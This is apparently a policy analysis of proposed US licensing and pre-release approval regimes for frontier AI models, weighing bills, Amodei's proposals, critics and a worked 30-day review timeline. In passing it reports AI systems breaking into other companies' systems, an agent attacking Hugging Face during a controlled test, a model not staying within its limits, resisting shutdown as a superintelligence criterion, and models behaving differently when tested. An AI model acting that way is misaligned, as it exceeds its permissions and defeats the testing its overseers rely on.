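| American AI Security Act | Release of a covered model, or deployment after substantial changes | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Yes, but lost if the government misses its deadline | Not among the reported triggers |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | None, as there is no routine government review | Can suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Yes, under an emergency order |
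| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development | New federal agency | Pause lasts until the agency exists | Bans release of superintelligence | Pause applies to development |
| Amodei's proposals | Training, internal deployment and release | Agencies or testers they license | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors | Yes | Yes |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to an ordinary licence. Its Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, wants a compulsory review because the June order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Developers would have to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological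 weapons. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, doesn't require government approval before release. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill's text (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) counts later fine-tuning towards that total, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

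A developer's duties under this bill would depend on its size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need an outside organisation to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. A licensed private organisation would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices are good enough.

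Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office.

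That standard is probably stricter than the one Commerce applied to Fable in June. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, officials would have struggled to show that Fable threatened an imminent catastrophe. But the standard would bind officials only when they used this law, so Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June unless Congress also limited the use of export controls.

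Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that Jay Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Obernolte's office says replacing the state laws would prevent a patchwork of regulations, but Amodei opposes weakening states' rules.

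Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the Act's criteria for superintelligence, including a system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how many of these criteria a system had to meet. If one were enough, the ban could cover models already on sale, because models already speed up AI research and have broken into other companies' systems.

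Other plans are less complete. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

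Amodei's proposals have become broader since June, when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block dangerous deployments. By November, he wanted rules that began before training, although he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would block training or deployment when a model reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He also proposed a separate wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker.

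### The case for approval

*Certified Safe* argues that developers left to themselves will take too much risk, because competition encourages them to skimp on safety and they collect the rewards while the public bears much of the danger. Their corporate governance hasn't restrained them well. Powerful models are also valuable enough for thieves or foreign governments to try to steal.

The paper opens with a 1937 disaster in which an American company sold a poisonous liquid medicine, mostly for children with strep throat. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was safe to drink. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. Nobody could collect every copy of a downloaded model, so a check before release is more valuable for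 open models than for drugs.

Requiring approval is practical partly because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a small number to examine. Developers also follow much the same steps in building these models, which makes it easier to decide when they should need approval. A company that needs approval also has a reason to tell the regulator what it knows about its model.

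The paper supports its choice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. However, a similar process may not produce a similar safety record for AI, because AI testers have no equivalent to aircraft engineers' decades of crash investigations or their fairly clear idea of what a safe flight looks like.

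Before training, the developer would predict how the model's capabilities would develop. During training, it could test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to check these predictions. Suppose the developer expects the model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, but the halfway checkpoint solves 45%. The regulator would learn that this model was hard to predict while there was still time to require better security or a different training plan. A review at release would come too late to prevent theft or misuse before then.

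Checkpoint tests could still underestimate the finished model's capabilities, since a partly trained model hasn't been through post-training. The paper acknowledges that its plan needs better tests, a clear definition of when a model is ready for release, and better ways to track the use of computing power. If Congress passed an approval law before these existed, officials would have to refuse models or approve them without a reliable standard.

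### Do the conditions for approval hold?

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that help approval regulation work for medicines. Frontier AI met some, but not all, of these conditions by late 2026.

To license a product, a regulator has to be able to identify it. A drug company submits a particular molecule, while an AI developer can change a model with more training, new safeguards or access to new tools. A regulator would have had to decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed in their safeguards, needed one licence or two. AI models therefore partly meet this condition, provided that officials explain which changes are large enough to need another review.

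The firms are easier to identify. Stan cites a Reuters report that named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, and a regulator could easily keep track of them and their closest rivals. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, which describes frontier AI well. It does not describe foreign developers outside American control or people who modify downloaded models.

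Measuring the risks is much harder. Drug trials usually include enough patients for regulators to estimate how often each known harm occurs. A catastrophic failure by an AI model might be far too rare to estimate this way. If a model did something disastrous once in every 10,000 long tasks, testers would have to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers can measure some dangerous abilities more directly, for example by counting how many simulated attacks a model completes. But these tests don't show whether a model's safeguards will stop people from using those abilities, and testers missed the way past Fable's safeguards. Testing whether people could lose control of a model is harder still, because the model may behave differently outside a test. Developers can find some of these problems before release, as OpenAI did when it discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra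 didn't reliably stay within its limits.

Drug trials are also difficult to hide. The company registers the drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside experts take part. An AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own servers without telling anyone, and can repeat a test until the model passes. A licensing law could make this harder to hide by requiring developers to register important tests in advance and keep every result.

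Regulators must also be able to see that a product is under development. Few patients will get an unapproved drug from a doctor or persuade an insurer to pay for it, so its maker struggles to profit. AI developers can benefit from a model without customers, because their own staff can use it. Cloud companies may notice large training runs, but not necessarily how a developer uses the finished model, so AI meets this condition only in part.

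Carpenter and Ezell point out that the law creates some of these conditions. Drug trials are visible partly because companies have to register them, and Congress could make AI testing more visible in the same way. But it can't create a reliable test for loss of control by passing a law. A licence limited to dangerous cyber and biological capabilities would therefore rest on better evidence than one that claimed to certify a model as safe in every respect.

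### Would a licence slow the wrong companies?

Daniel Castro argues against licensing in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. He thinks AI models are more like software, publishing or speech than like drugs. American law usually punishes harmful speech after publication and doesn't require people to get permission first. His comparison is weaker for agents that can break into another company's computers than for models that only answer questions.

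Castro also warns that an FAA safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years, while developers often build models in months. This is a good reason not to copy the FAA's timetable, but it is a weaker objection to the American AI Security Act, which sets a 60-day limit.

Foreign developers could gain ground while American ones wait. How much would depend on whether the law delayed development or only release. If development continued as before but every release was delayed by 30 days, American users would get each model 30 days later, and the delay wouldn't grow with each new model. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so 30 days would be roughly 8% to 16% of a lead of that size.

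Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait before developers could use each model to help build the next one might add up. If they made no progress on the next model during the wait, they would lose 180 to 270 days over three generations, enough to use up a six-month lead. The real loss should be much smaller because they could keep working with their older models. Still, competition with China is a stronger objection to this wait than to a 30-day review at release.

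Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. He supports three bills on chip exports. This plan could preserve some of the American lead only if the controls work. Critics in Congress already doubt that officials have enforced the existing ones well enough.

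Licensing could also protect big companies from newcomers, and Axios expected Anthropic's June proposals to revive that accusation (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic suggested exempting companies with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. These limits would spare most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply.

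Large developers may also prefer weaker rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI complained on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. If Bullock is right, lobbying for weak rules may be a bigger problem than incumbents using strict rules to keep out newcomers.

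### What about models anyone can download?

Castro argues that people will get powerful models from abroad if American companies can't release theirs. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, off federal devices. It wouldn't stop private individuals from using them.

A review gives little protection if people can already download an equally capable foreign model. It is more useful when the American model is ahead, because software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. Castro thinks governments should put more effort into fixing insecure software, since attackers exploited it long before frontier models existed. The two policies would work well together, because a review before release would give companies time to make the repairs.

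Requiring approval before release makes the most sense when an American developer plans to publish a model's weights, because officials couldn't order the developer to withdraw them later.

### Who would control the people granting licences?

Castro expects technical decisions to become political once companies need permission to release models. He notes that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering a rule that AI systems be "proven safe" before release. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, stressed that the administration wasn't picking winners. Castro also asks what would have happened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if officials could have held up all the company's commercial models.

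The Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of release, or hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. But it wants Congress to write clear rules that let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

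Rejecting a licensing law wouldn't remove political influence. Castro himself says that officials could control developers through government contracts, and Commerce has already used export controls. A licensing law with a published standard, a deadline and a written decision would give companies more protection than they had in June, but it would also give officials a permanent power that a future administration could misuse. Whether the protection outweighs that risk depends largely on the safeguards.

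Courts may be too slow to help with a short delay. If a case took six months, newer models would probably overtake the blocked one before the judgment. A company could ask for a quick temporary order, but judges may hesitate to overrule officials who cite secret evidence about national security. Disclosure and an automatic end date may therefore matter more than the right to sue.

### Could a licence give false confidence?

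Researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield warning that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

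A test can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a review catches 60% of them and rejects no safe ones. Of every 100 models, six would fail and 94 would pass, including four dangerous ones. The chance that an approved model was dangerous would fall from 10% to about 4.3%.

That improvement could disappear if people trusted the approval too much. If companies weakened their safeguards, or hospitals and power companies used approved models carelessly, the four remaining models could do more harm than they would have without a licence. The regulator should therefore say what it tested and what it couldn't test, and approval shouldn't protect developers from lawsuits.

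Companies might also learn to comply only on paper. thezvi accuses Anthropic of preparing one safety framework to comply with California's law and using a different one as its real policy. He thinks a determined company could probably game any requirements officials wrote for risk reports. Independent testers would make this harder if they could examine the model as well as the report.

### Ways to shorten the wait

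Automatically approving a model when a fixed review deadline passes gives developers a date to plan around, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. Experience with drug regulation shows that deadlines can also bunch decisions together. Congress found the FDA's original 60-day limit for refusing a drug too short and raised it to 180 days in 1962. For AI models, Congress could reduce the risk by funding enough testers or by allowing an extension when they find a specific problem.

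Reviewers could start examining a model during training. The European Medicines Agency did something similar with Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. It began examining data on 6 October 2020, before the companies had formally applied, and recommended approval on 21 December, about three weeks after they did. An ordinary review can take up to 210 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. The agency gave the vaccine exceptional priority, so AI reviewers would probably save less time.

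Starting a review early creates different problems. Reviewers may waste their work if the developer abandons the model, and their tests may miss abilities that appear late in training. They might also find it harder to refuse a model after helping its developer for months. *Certified Safe* saves the decisive experiments for the finished model, so reviewers should be less likely to miss late abilities.

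The FRONTIER Act would license private testers, who could add staff quickly. Gottheimer objects that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Private testers may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The bill would require annual reports to Congress on whether testers remain independent from the AI industry, but a tester could still approve a bad model before the next report.

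The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example of this kind of delegation. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the plane, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes happened outside the United States, so the low American death count in *Certified Safe* doesn't include them. Delegation wasn't the only cause, but the crashes suggest that a regulator needs enough expertise to check what private testers tell it.

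Evaluators embedded in companies could learn about a model before its formal review. Gupta writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants to let outside experts verify a developer's safety claims. METR's discovery of unreleased Anthropic models shows that outsiders can learn a lot from this access. No one has yet measured well how much time it would save in a review. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, and they could leak valuable secrets.

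Staged release lets some customers use a model while testing continues. The trusted partners for GPT-5.6, for example, could use it without delay while everyone else waited. The main danger is favouritism, because someone has to choose the partners. A published selection rule and a time limit on the partner stage would reduce this risk. Early customers may also use the model more carefully than the public will, so a trouble-free trial doesn't prove that general release is safe.

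In a regulatory sandbox, firms try out a product on a small scale while officials supervise them and relax some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known example in 2016. The authority reported in its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch. The authority chose which firms took part, so many might have succeeded without the sandbox.

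*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) compared British sandbox firms with firms that didn't enter. Those that entered raised about 15% more funding afterwards, and their chance of raising any money rose by about 50%. This is evidence that the sandbox helped young companies, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer. Investors may have taken entry as a sign of official support, whether or not it shortened any review.

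A sandbox for frontier models would need strict limits on what the models could access. An AI agent that escapes a trial can harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a small financial company can usually repay the few customers it harms. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a controlled test. It seems reasonable to reduce paperwork during a trial, but weakening security could defeat the trial's purpose.

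### One model under a 30-day rule

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force and a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027. The developer needs until 16 March to prepare its servers for release, and the NSA needs 40 days to test the model fully. The model has a flaw that lets users bypass its safeguards.

If testing begins only when the developer submits the finished model on 1 March, the NSA can't finish in 30 days. It uses the extension and finds the flaw on 10 April. The developer takes ten days to repair it and the NSA takes another five to check the repair, so the model comes out on 25 April.

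If testing begins on 1 February, the NSA can do 25 days of work on nearly finished copies. It finds the flaw early enough for the developer to fix it before training ends. The NSA has to repeat five days of tests on the final model, which leaves 20 days of work after submission. The model comes out on 21 March.

| | Testing begins at submission | Testing begins a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1 March | 1 March |
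| Release | 25 April | 21 March |
| Delay beyond the developer's own preparations | 40 days | 5 days |
| Share of a 49-day lead lost if rivals don't wait | 82% | 10% |

If the NSA started late and missed the 30-day deadline without extending it, the developer could release the model on 31 March. The delay would be only 15 days, but the public would get the model with a flaw that nobody had found.

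The developer could start using the model to build its successor on 1 March, whichever of these dates applied. Amodei's proposed wait would delay that until 30 April or 30 May, even if the NSA had approved the model for public release weeks earlier.
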